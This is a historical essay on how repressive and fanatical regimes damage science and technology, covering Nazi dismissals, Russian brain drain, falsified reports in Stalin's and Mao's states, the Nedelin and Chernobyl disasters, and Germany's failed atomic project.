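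Together, these studies suggest that much of the harm comes late. A regime that expels scientists loses their work and some of their collaborators' work at once, but most of those who remain carry on as before. The larger loss comes perhaps ten or twenty years later, when the students the expelled scientists would have trained should be taking over. A government preparing for war within a few years may never suffer most of that loss. The danger is greater in a new field, where a handful of people may hold most of the knowledge.

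The dismissals also do not account for all of Germany's later scientific decline. Waldinger cites quantitative work in which the economist Bruce Weinberg concludes that the dismissals contributed only mildly to the shift of scientific leadership to the United States.

### What the United States gained

Expelling scientists can also speed up research in rival countries, which widens the regime's lag even if its own research does not slow down. In *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013) measured the gain to American invention in chemistry, where patents are a good record of what people invent. Twenty-six of the dismissed chemists worked in the United States. The study compared 60 classes of technology in which these émigrés held patents with 106 classes in which only other German chemists did. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose 31% in the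 émigrés' fields relative to the others, excluding the émigrés' own patents.

The émigrés might have moved into fields that were about to grow anyway. To deal with this, Moser and colleagues made a second estimate using the fields in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when they could not have been planning American careers. That estimate was higher, at 71%, possibly because antisemitism kept émigrés out of the most promising American jobs. The chemical company DuPont, for instance, turned down the biochemist Carl Neuberg because he "looked" too Jewish. Both figures are uncertain, and the estimates become less precise once the analysis allows for each field's earlier growth.

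Most of the increase came from inventors who were new to the émigrés' fields, and most of them had never patented in any of the 166 classes. Americans already working in those fields did not become more productive. This fits what happened in Germany, where eminent scientists mattered mainly for the people they attracted and trained.

The effect was largest in the 1950s and early 1960s, too late to influence the Second World War. During the war, the refugee physicists Leo Szilard, Eugene Wigner, Edward Teller and Hans Bethe worked on the Manhattan Project, and two refugees in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated in 1940 how little uranium a bomb would need. A study of chemistry patents cannot show what the refugees contributed to weapons, or how much longer the bomb would have taken without them, because physicists rarely patented their work and governments kept much of it secret.

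### Losing contact with the frontier

A country can keep all its scientists and still lose touch with what others are discovering. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, studied the split between scientists in the Allied and German-led camps that began in 1914. The war delayed journals and stopped international conferences, and afterwards Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies. The share of citations going to recent work from the other camp fell by about 85%. Citations to its prewar work did not fall in the same way, which suggests that scientists had not seen the new papers rather than refused to credit an enemy.

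Iaria and colleagues then compared scientists who had relied on the other camp's best research, such as American biochemists, with scientists who could find the best research at home, such as American biologists. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Scientists who had relied on foreign research also produced less Nobel-nominated work and introduced fewer new concepts that later appeared in patents. The losses were far larger among the most productive scientists.

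The estimates cover the war and the boycott together, so they don't measure the effect of a boycott alone. American scientists could still draw on research from Britain and France, which were on the same side. A single isolated regime would probably fare worse, because it would lose contact with almost all frontier research, while other countries would lose only that regime's contribution. But blocking a scientific paper is much harder now than it was in 1914.

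### Russia since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led scientists to leave Russia and isolated Russian science. Russia is not among the three states that Althaus and colleagues count as clearly fanatical, so its experience is better evidence about repression, war and sanctions than about fanaticism.

Estimates of how many scientists have left Russia vary widely. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Haemorrhaging Brains* (2024) used ORCID, an international register of researchers, and found at least 2,500 departures in 2022 and 2023, including some 1,600 people who had moved to a foreign institution, according to The Moscow Times (2024). A senior member of the Russian Academy of Sciences put the loss at more than 50,000 researchers over a five-year period that began before the invasion.

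A more useful figure comes from Lovakov (2025), whom Ding (2026) cites in *Frontlines and Faultlines*. Lovakov estimates that Russia is losing about 0.8% of its active researchers a year. At that rate it would take about twenty years to lose 15%, the share of physicists that German and Austrian universities dismissed between 1933 and 1940. The Academy's president has declared that scholars are returning in large numbers, but Goble (2025) reports research from Moscow's Higher School of Economics which found that the outflow had slowed without stopping. Among wartime emigrants of all kinds, no more than 8% had returned since the summer of 2023, according to The Bell's *Are Russia's War Emigrants Heading Home?*

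As in Germany, a count of the people who left may understate the loss. *Digital Traces of Brain Drain* (2022) tracked very active software developers who had been in Russia a year before the invasion. By November 2022, 11.1% of them listed a new country, compared with 2.8% of those in similar countries nearby. Those who left had been more active than those who stayed, and more central to the network of developers who write code together.

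Russian scientists have published less since the invasion of Ukraine, but the reason is unclear. In *The Influence of Geopolitics on Research Activity and International Collaboration in Science*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024) found a dramatic fall in Russian articles in Web of Science, a major index of journals. The proportion with foreign co-authors held fairly steady outside particle physics, so they attribute the fall more to causes inside Russia than to the loss of foreign partners. Incentives may also explain some of the fall, because government programs had encouraged Russian universities for years to publish in indexed journals, and the universities lost access to Web of Science in 2022.

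Sánchez Bachiller (2025), in *The Academic Cost of International Conflict*, compared economists in Russia with similar economists elsewhere and found that the invasion of Ukraine reduced the number of journal papers by those in Russia by 9.4%. He argues that they were as productive as before but had difficulty getting published. This is doubtful, because he also estimates that their total output, including unpublished papers, fell by about 14%.

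Orlova (2026), in *Transformation of Science and Education in Russia under Sanctions 2022–2026*, argues that isolation has badly damaged the social sciences and humanities but has not weakened the natural sciences or technology. The Academy estimates that Russia lost access to 97.5% of the world's subscription-based research, but China has supplied equipment, laboratories and access to databases. The Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology alone has signed more than 35 agreements since 2022, in AI, quantum technology and materials science. Agreements are weak evidence of results, and Orlova expects long-term harm from political control and from dependence on so few partners. Still, China's help shows that a boycott can cut a regime off only if most of the leading scientific countries join it.

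The evidence on AI is indirect. Russia was far behind before the war, publishing fewer than 50 peer-reviewed AI papers in 2019 while the United States published more than 2,000, according to Fortune (2022). Wartime emigration therefore cannot explain most of the gap, though it probably makes catching up harder. When the Russian tech company Yandex split up, most of its 26,000 staff stayed in Russia, while about 1,300 people abroad joined a separate company focused on AI. The Kremlin apparently decided against nationalizing Yandex outright because it feared further departures, according to Bloomberg's *Ukraine War Brain Drain From Putin's Russia Is Far From Over*.

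### Forbidding scientists to leave

A government that fears losing its scientists can forbid them to leave. In 1934 the Soviet Union detained the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa during a visit home and did not let him return to Cambridge, where he had worked for more than a decade. It built him an institute in Moscow and bought his Cambridge equipment. In 1937 he discovered the superfluidity of liquid helium, which Landau later explained. A scientist can evidently do excellent work in a country he is not free to leave, if the state gives him a laboratory and does not interfere in his subject.

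An exit ban keeps practical know-how in the country, along with the people who can teach the next generation. This may be its main benefit, given how much Germany lost through poorer training and hiring. The ban also denies rivals the kind of gain the United States made in chemistry.

But a ban on emigration does not help a regime's own research if the regime will not employ the scientists it keeps. The few dismissed scientists who survived in Nazi Germany could no longer use university laboratories. The Soviet chemist Veniamin Levich lost his university post after he applied to emigrate to Israel in 1972. The authorities stopped him from taking his knowledge abroad until 1978 but made little use of it themselves.

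Closing the border can also cause the isolation that Iaria and colleagues studied, particularly if it stops scientists from attending conferences or working in foreign laboratories. The most productive scientists, whom a regime would most want to keep, probably lose the most from this isolation.

Fear can restrict international contact even without a formal ban. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *About 2,500 Scientists Left Russia Since Start of Full-Scale War* (2024), it became known in late 2023 that Russia's education ministry had asked the Academy's institutes for lists of employees taking part in international scientific events. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Scientists in Russia*, Vladimir Marakhonov, a physicist who left for Finland in 2022, describes scientists who keep quiet because the state can declare them traitors. Threats and closed borders don't bring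 back people who have already left, and both give those people good reason not to visit.

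## Suppressed bad news and technological disasters

A government that frightens its experts into silence loses the information they would have given it. In 1937 Soviet statisticians held a census and found several million fewer people than Stalin expected, largely because of the famine. The government executed the officials in charge. The Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* calls this an extreme example of a state manipulating its statistics. The officials who ran the next census, in 1939, reported a total that Stalin liked better. After that, anyone who read a Soviet population figure, including Stalin, had reason to wonder whether officials had falsified it out of fear.

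### How exaggeration accumulates

Small lies compound in a long chain of command. Suppose a district harvests 100 tons of grain and the report passes through five tiers of officials, each of whom adds 10% to please the next. The ruler reads a figure of 161 tons (100 × 1.1⁵). If he then takes 40% of the reported harvest, he collects 64 tons and leaves the farmers 36, instead of the 60 they would have kept under an accurate report.

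Exaggeration also hides the effects of the ruler's mistakes from him. Suppose officials used to report honestly, and the ruler then introduces a bad policy and punishes its critics. The harvest falls to 80 tons, but five tiers of frightened officials inflate the figure to 129, so he concludes that the policy is working and extends it.

A ruler cannot tell how much to discount any particular report, because officials differ in how frightened or ambitious they are. If he knew that every tier added 10%, he could divide the reported figure by 1.61.

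### Why insecure rulers choose weak advisers

*Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), by Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, explains why a ruler might not want to appoint people able enough to see through misleading reports. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach calls it the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. In the model, a dictator relies on a vizier, or chief adviser, whom plotters may try to bribe.

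In a simplified example, suppose one plotter in four is strong enough to win with the vizier's help, and a vizier who joins a losing plot dies. An incompetent vizier cannot tell strong plotters from weak ones, so he stays loyal because joining a plot means a three-in-four chance of death. A competent vizier turns in the weak plotters and joins the strong ones, whom the dictator most needs to stop. A mediocre vizier therefore looks safer when the dictator has more strong enemies. Higher pay does little to keep a competent vizier loyal, because the dictator can pay only if he survives.

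Zakharov (2016) gives another reason in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*. Incompetent subordinates have poor prospects under any other ruler, so they have more to gain from keeping the present one in power.

In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), one of the vizier paper's two authors described its model as a "toy model", useful for illustration but not for precise forecasts. The model is about insecurity, so it applies to a cynical dictator as much as to a fanatical one. It also concerns people close to power. A brilliant metallurgist is of little use in a coup, which may help explain how dictators surrounded by yes-men can still employ excellent engineers.

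### Grain reports in the Great Leap Forward

In 1958 Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialize China within a few years. He had spent the previous months attacking senior colleagues who wanted to go more slowly. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) describes how he forced Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun, who ran economic planning, to confess to "rightist conservatism". Cautious provincial leaders lost their posts, and enthusiastic ones were promoted.

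Local officials responded by competing to report false harvests. On June 8, 1958, a commune in Henan province announced a wheat yield equal to about 15 tons per hectare. By September, officials in Guangdong were claiming about 450 tons of rice per hectare, which is physically impossible. All 22 provinces for which Fan and colleagues give figures overstated that year's grain output, from 13% in Jilin to 308% in Shandong. A reported 100 tons therefore meant 88 tons in Jilin and about 25 in Shandong, so applying the same correction to every province would not have produced accurate figures.

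Mao began to worry about what to do with the surplus. At his suggestion the country reduced the area sown with grain from 128 million hectares in 1958 to 116 million in 1959. Although the harvest shrank in 1959, the state collected 10% more grain and exported a record 4.16 million tons.

Fan and colleagues compared two decisions about grain to work out who knew about the famine. Beijing decided how much to move between provinces, while provincial officials decided how much of the grain they had collected to return to hungry peasants. By 1959, officials in the worst-hit provinces were returning more grain, so they evidently knew. Beijing gave those provinces no systematic relief until 1961, when about fifteen million people had already died. Beijing had no independent way to check the reports, because the state had closed the grain markets and controlled the press, and local officials staged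 what visiting leaders saw.

Fan and colleagues conclude that the central government was largely unaware of the famine. Their evidence does not fully support this, because a government can know that people are hungry and still take their grain. Mao also had at least one clear warning. In July 1959 his defense minister, Peng Dehuai, criticized the campaign in a private letter. Mao circulated the letter, dismissed Peng and began a new purge of "rightists", which gave everyone else more reason to keep quiet.

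False reports were only part of the cause of the famine. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, calculate that the countryside as a whole kept almost three times as much food as it needed to avoid mass deaths, but the food was in the wrong places. The government set each region's quota in advance from past harvests and could not easily lower it when a crop failed, so productive regions with large shortfalls gave up too much. Meng and colleagues attribute 32% to 43% of the deaths to this system. An honest report of the 1959 harvest would have saved few of those people unless Beijing could also have changed the quotas in time.

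### Checking growth figures from space

Governments still exaggerate their output, and satellite data can help estimate by how much, because places generally grow brighter at night as their economies grow. Henderson, Storeygard and Weil (2012), in *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space*, developed a method for using this light to improve growth estimates where official accounts are poor. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, found that the same increase in light goes with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies. He estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%. At that rate, true growth of 4% would be reported as 5.4%, and after twenty years the economy would look about 30% larger than it was.

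Martinez tested whether autocracies differ in some way that changes how much light their economies give off. In an earlier version of the study, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2017), he found that differences in economic structure, electrification, urbanization and the quality of statistical agencies did not explain the gap. The pattern of the exaggeration also points to deliberate manipulation. In the Harris School of Public Policy's *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance*, he explains that autocracies inflate public investment and government spending, which outsiders cannot check, but leave trade figures alone because their trading partners keep records too.

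The economist Ho Fai Chan and co-authors, also using night lights, found that democratic governments over-report growth too, and gain support in the polls when they do.

The 35% figure is an average for autocracies, very few of which are fanatical. It also measures how much governments mislead the public, and rulers may keep better figures for themselves. China's former premier Li Keqiang reportedly distrusted the official GDP numbers when he ran a province, and looked at electricity use, rail freight and bank lending instead.

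### The launch-pad explosion of 1960

On October 24, 1960, a fully fueled R-16, a new Soviet intercontinental missile, exploded on its launch pad at Baikonur in Kazakhstan with about 250 people nearby. The official count eventually reached 92 dead, including Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the country's missile forces. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster*, which cites the rocket designer Boris Chertok, engineers had planned the first launch for July 1961, but Nedelin moved it forward to mark the anniversary of the revolution on November 7, 1960.

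The fullest account is RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster*. After the crew fueled the missile on October 23, they found it leaking more than 140 drops a minute. That day a faulty control panel burst the wrong set of membranes, letting corrosive propellant into the fuel lines. The crew then had at most two days to launch. General Konstantin Gerchik, who ran the test range, later said his team proposed draining the missile and taking it off the pad, but their superiors refused. By some accounts, Nedelin shouted that nobody would have time for such things in a nuclear war.

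The next day, after the Kremlin had called at least twice to ask when the missile would fly, Nedelin went to the pad and sat down within 20 meters of it. Safety rules required all nonessential personnel to leave, but neither Gerchik nor the officer in charge of the tests felt able to enforce them in front of their commander. About half an hour before the planned launch, someone reset a switch after the missile's batteries were already live, and the second-stage engine fired into the full tank below it.

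Nedelin already knew about the repeated faults and could see the crowd around him. Better reporting would not have helped much, because nobody present had the authority to stop him.

After the disaster, officials told the hospital which chemical had poisoned the survivors only when doctors had asked several times. Newspapers announced that Nedelin had died in a plane crash, and the authorities advised the other victims' families to tell the same story. A government commission under Leonid Brezhnev found a design flaw in the control system, blamed managers for overconfidence and recommended better safety measures, but punished nobody.

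### The control rods at Chernobyl

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on April 26, 1986 was an RBMK, a Soviet design with two dangerous features. First, steam in its cooling water could speed up the nuclear reaction, which boiled more water and made more steam. Second, lowering its control rods, which are meant to absorb neutrons and slow the reaction, could briefly speed it up at the bottom of the core. Most of the rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part, and when a rod was fully raised, more than a meter of water lay beneath the graphite. As the rod came down, the graphite displaced this water, which absorbs more neutrons than graphite does.

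The danger was greatest when nearly all the rods were fully raised, as they were that night during an electrical test. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers, considers it likely that the emergency shutdown itself made an unstable situation destructive. In an appendix, a Soviet commission estimates that with about as few rods in the core as that night, the reaction would have sped up during the first eight seconds of an emergency shutdown, and the reactor exploded within about that time.

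Experts had known of these problems for years. After an accident at a Leningrad RBMK in 1975, a ministry commission recognized that the design was at fault, and the Kurchatov Institute, the reactor's scientific supervisor, called for a faster shutdown system. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect, and operators of other RBMKs never learned the real cause. They received a new rule about how many rods to keep in the core. But a Chernobyl operator recalled in Nuclear Engineering International that staff thought the rule was meant to help them spread power evenly; nobody had told them that the emergency shutdown depended on it.

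In late 1983, engineers measured the effect of the rods directly while starting up two reactors, one at Ignalina in Lithuania and the one that later exploded at Chernobyl. This time, the reactor's design institute warned several power stations, including Chernobyl, in a letter of February 1984, which the history website Forgotten Chernobyl has published in translation. The institute proposed limiting how many rods operators could raise completely, but it also called the effect "a known phenomenon" and noted that it had never appeared when all the rods came down together. The Kurchatov Institute was more worried and warned that closer analysis would probably uncover other dangerous situations. The designers still did not change the rods, and the power stations did not adopt the limit. According to the IAEA report, many people assumed that the dangerous conditions would never occur.

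Few people were in a position to challenge that assumption. Until 1984, the nuclear safety regulator was part of the ministry responsible for the reactor's design. At a Politburo meeting in July 1986, a representative of the regulator admitted that people knew about the steam problem when they approved the design, and that the agency never went back to examine it, according to notes published by the National Security Archive.

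The National Security Archive's *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1986) records that, at the same meeting, the head of the government inquiry told the leadership about the control rods but put most of the blame on the operators. He also reported 1,042 emergency shutdowns at Soviet nuclear plants in five years. When Soviet experts presented the accident to an international meeting in Vienna in late August, they blamed the operators and left out the rod flaw. Soviet experts acknowledged the flaw publicly in 1987, after Western analysts had suggested it. The regulator opened a new inquiry in 1990. The inquiry's chairman later told Nuclear Engineering International that the designers and the Kurchatov Institute had refused to hand over the reactor's recorded data.

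### Challenger and what open societies do differently

Open societies also ignore engineers' warnings. On January 28, 1986, three months before Chernobyl, the American space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals in a booster rocket had failed in the cold. Engineers had known since 1981 that hot gas could damage the seals. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the boosters, warned his managers in writing of a possible catastrophe. The night before the launch, he and his colleagues argued against flying. NASA officials objected to their advice, and the company's managers overruled the engineers.

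The American nuclear industry had a case similar to the Leningrad accident. In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and misled the operators. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged his company to warn other plants, but the warning had not reached Three Mile Island by 1979, when much the same thing happened there and part of the core melted.

The larger differences came after the disasters.

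| Disaster | Public explanation | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Great Leap famine | Blamed mainly on weather; scale emerged in the 1980s | Relief about two years after mass deaths began |
| R-16 explosion, 1960 | 29 years later | Missile flew in February 1961, after about three months |
| Challenger, 1986 | Full report after about four months | Redesigned boosters flew after 32 months |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Partial account after four months; rod flaw admitted in 1987 | Main technical measures announced within about six weeks |

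Soviet engineers responded to technical faults quickly, sometimes faster than NASA. After Chernobyl they added absorbers, redesigned the control rods and cut the time to insert them from 18 seconds to 12. But when an inquiry is secret, only the people allowed to read its findings can learn from them. President Reagan appointed a commission within a week of the Challenger accident, and it questioned managers and engineers on television. Boisjoly testified, and although some colleagues shunned him and he left the company, he was free to spend years lecturing other engineers about what had gone wrong.

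Public inquiries do not guarantee that anyone learns from a disaster. In 2003 NASA lost the shuttle Columbia after a piece of foam hit its wing during launch. Engineers worried about damage had asked for images of the wing, but managers turned them down. A few famous disasters also cannot show how often each kind of society ignores warnings, particularly when one kind hid its accidents for decades.

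### Ideology, secrecy, hierarchy and haste

Ideology did the most harm in the Great Leap Forward. Mao's program promised enormous harvests, so an official who reported a poor one was contradicting Mao and risked being labeled a rightist. Haste also mattered. In *China's Great Leap*, An, Li and Yang (2001) blame the collapse in grain output on an impossible timetable for industrialization, which took too many resources away from farming.

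People stood next to a leaking missile because Nedelin was in a hurry and his officers deferred to him, as officers defer to commanders in most armies, not because Marxism required it. At Chernobyl, secrecy and a dependent regulator explain more than doctrine does, although official confidence in Soviet reactors made the warnings easier to dismiss. In the Challenger disaster, pressure from the launch schedule and the chain of command was enough to make managers dismiss warnings, without any such doctrine.

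Fanaticism worsens these ordinary failings by making honesty more dangerous. Boisjoly lost friends and a job, but Stalin's census officials were killed. A fanatical ruler may also want to believe good news so badly that he does not discount it the way an ordinary boss would discount flattery. Fan and colleagues suspect this happened to Mao.

The damage also depends on how easily people can hide a failure. Nobody could hide the R-16 explosion from Moscow, and the missile still flew five months earlier than its engineers had originally planned. The flaw in the RBMK's control rods went uncorrected for years because the reactors rarely met the conditions that exposed it. A regime that punishes bad news should therefore do better with weapons it can test than with systems that fail rarely, or that fail where nobody the ruler trusts is present to see it.

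## Why Germany never built an atomic bomb

The dates do not fit the popular explanation, which Althaus and colleagues partly accept, that Nazi Germany had no atomic bomb because it rejected the theory it needed as "Jewish physics". The army brought Heisenberg into its uranium project in September 1939, more than a year after Himmler had forbidden further attacks on him, and the project used modern nuclear theory from its first months. If fanaticism kept Germany from building a bomb, it did so mostly in other ways.

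### From fission to the Uranium Club

A uranium nucleus that absorbs a neutron can split in two. This process, called fission, releases energy and several more neutrons, and if those neutrons split other nuclei, a chain reaction follows. Only uranium-235, which makes up 0.7% of natural uranium, splits easily. Slow neutrons are far more likely to split it, so a reactor can run on natural uranium if it contains a moderator, a light material such as graphite or heavy water that slows the neutrons. A bomb has to react too fast for the neutrons to be slowed, so it needs a nearly pure supply of material that splits easily. One way to get this is enrichment, which separates uranium-235 from the common uranium-238. Enrichment is very hard because the two are chemically identical and differ in mass by little more than 1%. The other way is to run a reactor, which turns some of the uranium-238 into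 plutonium, a different element that chemists can extract from the used fuel.

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in Berlin in December 1938, and two exiles, Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch, explained it. In April 1939 Paul Harteck, a chemist in Hamburg, wrote to the Army Ordnance Office that fission might yield a powerful explosive. He later said he had written because there was no money for research. Just before the war the office took control of nuclear research and put Kurt Diebner, a physicist on its staff, in charge. In September it assembled the group of scientists known as the Uranium Club.

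Heisenberg gave the group its theory that winter. He concluded that a reactor could run on natural uranium with heavy water or very pure carbon, and that a new kind of explosive would require almost pure uranium-235. Popp and de Klerk (2023), in *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)*, point out that he reached the second conclusion through faulty reasoning, because he pictured a bomb as a reactor running out of control. He also thought that enrichment would take an enormous technical effort, and the army came to believe that no uranium bomb would be ready during the war.

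In the summer of 1940, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a close colleague of Heisenberg's, realized that a reactor would produce a new element that might serve as an explosive. This was the easier route to a bomb. He had the wrong element in mind, but an American paper that reached Berlin by August pointed to the right one, element 94, later named plutonium. Germany had just defeated France, and the Uranium Club started no experiments on the element.

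### The 1942 review and the meeting with Speer

By December 1941 the invasion of the Soviet Union had stalled, and Army Ordnance had to concentrate on projects that would produce results within about nine months. It reviewed the uranium work in a long report of February 1942. The introduction and conclusion praised element 94 (plutonium) as a possible explosive. But *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) found that the technical part, which drew on about 140 secret reports, contained no work on element 94. The army handed the project back to the civilian Reich Research Council.

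The scientists now had to persuade politicians that their work mattered, partly to avoid being sent to the front. According to the historian Mark Walker, Heisenberg told political leaders in a talk that uranium-235 and element 94 were explosives of "utterly unimaginable effect", but he did not promise a bomb in time for the war.

In June 1942 Albert Speer, the armaments minister, met the scientists and several generals, and concluded that Germany could not have a bomb before the war ended. He offered to build cyclotrons at least as large as America's. These particle accelerators were then the only means of making plutonium to study. Heisenberg declined, saying Germans lacked the experience. Popp and de Klerk call this answer "completely nonsensical", since Wolfgang Gentner, a German physicist, had worked with a cyclotron at Berkeley and had just got another running in occupied Paris.

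Reactor research continued until the spring of 1945, when Heisenberg's last experiment, in the town of Haigerloch, still fell short of a self-sustaining chain reaction.

Germany's whole atomic project cost about 10 million marks, or $4 million at the 1940 exchange rate, whereas the Manhattan Project cost $2 billion. The German project employed fewer than 100 people, scattered over 22 institutes. Germany instead spent 2 billion marks on the V-2 rocket. Popp and colleagues calculate that the V-2 weighed about as heavily on the German economy as the Manhattan Project did on the American one. The Nazi government was therefore willing to gamble on an expensive and unproven weapon.

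### The graphite that absorbed too many neutrons

The best-known story of a German blunder is about the moderator. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen, in Heidelberg, tested the purest graphite that Siemens made in quantity. They built a sphere of it 110 centimeters across, put a neutron source in the middle and measured how far slow neutrons spread before the graphite absorbed them. The typical distance was 36 centimeters, but Heisenberg's figures implied 61. They concluded that graphite would not work, and the project depended on heavy water, which came from a single factory in occupied Norway. After the war Heisenberg blamed Bothe, saying that air between the graphite blocks had spoiled the measurement.

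Park, Herzele and Koeth simulated the experiment with modern data and found that Bothe had judged the graphite correctly (*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II*, 2025). It contained about seven boron atoms for every million carbon atoms. A boron atom absorbs roughly 200,000 times as many slow neutrons as a carbon atom, so those seven absorbed more than the million carbon atoms did. The Siemens graphite therefore absorbed about 2.4 times as many neutrons as pure carbon would have, compared with 1.3 times for the best graphite in the first American reactor. Air gaps cannot explain the result, because even 1% of air would have more than doubled the absorption again.

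Bothe did make a mistake, but it was harmless. He burned some of the graphite to see whether impurities were responsible, found that the ash absorbed too few neutrons to explain his result, and concluded that carbon itself was unsuitable. The impurity was boron, and much of it had escaped as gas. Wilhelm Hanle, another member of the Uranium Club, detected the boron a few months later, but Bothe apparently never heard of it directly, because the army circulated reports only to people it thought needed them. Enrico Fermi, who was leading the American reactor experiments, burned a sample within two weeks of Bothe, and was also baffled by the missing boron.

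The Americans overcame the problem because they had better raw material. Manufacturers make the purest graphite from petroleum coke, a residue of oil refining. In the winter of 1941–42, two physicists visited a Pennsylvania company that was using an exceptionally clean local supply. This coke did about twice as much to reduce absorption as the heat treatment that other manufacturers added later. Germany had lost its imports of American petroleum coke in January 1940, and its graphite makers turned increasingly to coke from coal, which was less pure and which steelmakers desperately needed.

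In 1947 a former Siemens manager told Heisenberg that the company could have supplied purer graphite if anyone had asked. Park and colleagues, however, suspect that he was thinking of heat treatment, which removes metals but leaves boron behind. Nobody invented a good way to remove the boron until 1947. In 2023 Popp and de Klerk still called the decision against graphite dubious and blamed it for a two-year delay, but in their 2026 paper with the physicist Cameron Reed they accept that it was correct.

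### The calculation that two refugees made

Pure graphite was scarce in Germany, but a physicist needs only pencil and paper to estimate how much uranium-235 a bomb requires. The first to do it properly were two refugees in England: Otto Frisch, who had left Hamburg in 1933, and Rudolf Peierls, who came from Berlin and had earned his doctorate under Heisenberg. In about February 1940, Frisch asked Peierls what would happen if somebody had a large piece of pure uranium-235 (Reed, 2025, *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*). Peierls had recently published a formula for the critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction. With rough numbers, it gave about 600 grams.

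The critical mass of uranium-235 is about 46 kilograms, far more than Frisch and Peierls calculated, because they greatly overestimated how readily it splits. The rest of their physics was sound. The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* explained in a few pages how to enrich the uranium, how to set off the bomb by bringing two pieces together, and how radioactive material would drift downwind. They warned that Germany might already be building such a weapon and urged Britain to start at once.

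A British government committee's 1941 report strongly influenced the American program. American scientists needed the help, since in May 1941 their own official committee was still describing bombs that used slow neutrons. The underestimate of the critical mass may even have helped, because a bomb that takes a pound of uranium-235 sounds far more affordable than one that takes a hundred pounds.

Popp and colleagues think the greatest obstacle to a German bomb was that officials never received an estimate of how one would work or what it would do. Without that estimate, they had no basis for spending billions on a bomb. Heisenberg gave the explosive about half a page in a 42-page report on reactors, and nobody developed the idea further.

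A lack of equipment also held back the work on plutonium. In 1939, 14 cyclotrons were operating worldwide, nine of them in the United States. Germany had only a very small accelerator at Bonn, and Bothe's cyclotron in Heidelberg did not start up until 1944. Without a cyclotron or a working reactor, Hahn could make only traces of new elements, far too little plutonium to detect. Nobody has explained why the army neglected cyclotrons. Aryan physics is unlikely to be the reason, because Lenard and Stark admired experiments and distrusted theory.

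### Whether a German bomb was possible

Popp and colleagues used records of the Manhattan Project to estimate what a German bomb would have required, and they rule out a uranium bomb. Work on the uranium bomb, including enrichment, took two-thirds of the Manhattan Project's money and labor. By the end of the war, the enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were using almost 1% of all American electricity, and the United States generated about three times as much electricity as Germany. Enrichment plants as large as Oak Ridge's would also have been hard for Allied bombers to miss in Germany.

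By one assessment, Germany could just barely have built a few plutonium bombs if it had begun a large, well-organized program by about the middle of 1940. A reactor produces about three-quarters of a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt. A 100-megawatt reactor would therefore have needed 80 days to make the 6 kilograms for one bomb, plus time for the fuel to cool and for chemists to extract the plutonium. German experts already knew much about shaped explosive charges, which would have helped them compress the plutonium.

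Germany lacked almost everything else it needed. An American heavy-water reactor that ran at only 0.3 megawatts used 6,300 kilograms of heavy water, more than four times what Heisenberg had at Haigerloch. Germany produced less than 14 tons of uranium metal during the war, while Oak Ridge's pilot reactor held 100 tons. The Germans would probably also have had to put the reactor and the intensely radioactive chemical plant underground to escape the bombing.

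Germany would also have had only four years to build a bomb, from the discovery of the plutonium route to the Normandy landings. The Allies took more than five years to get from the Frisch–Peierls memorandum to their first test, with far greater resources and no bombs falling on their factories. For Germany to succeed by June 1944, almost everything would have had to go right.

### Farm Hall and the dispute over trying

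In July 1945 the Allies brought ten German scientists to Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recorded their conversations. When the news of Hiroshima arrived on August 6, Heisenberg at first refused to believe it and blamed the story on "some dilettante in America". He then tried to explain how the bomb worked and got the critical mass badly wrong. *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* recounts that Hans Bethe, who had worked on the American bomb, took this error as proof that Heisenberg had never worked on one.

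Within a day or so the scientists were discussing whether they had wanted to succeed. Weizsäcker suggested that they had failed because the physicists had all been unwilling, on principle, to build a bomb. Hahn did not believe him, and Erich Bagge, a younger physicist, privately called the idea absurd. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (2022) explains why the transcripts never settled the matter. The Allies kept no recordings, transcribed only what interested them, and preserved most of it only in English translation. The ten men also disagreed with one another and sometimes contradicted themselves.

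Walker (2024), in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, attributes much of the confusion at Farm Hall to a lack of information and a desperate wish not to have been outdone. He also argues that whether the Germans tried to build a bomb depends on the meaning of "try", because the state never made the necessary industrial effort but the scientists worked as hard as they could with the materials they had. He has a good case on reactors, since the Leipzig experiment that first multiplied neutrons, in the spring of 1942, came at about the same time as Fermi's comparable result. Harteck also spent years on enrichment, first with a method that failed and then with centrifuges, which shortages and air raids kept at the experimental stage.

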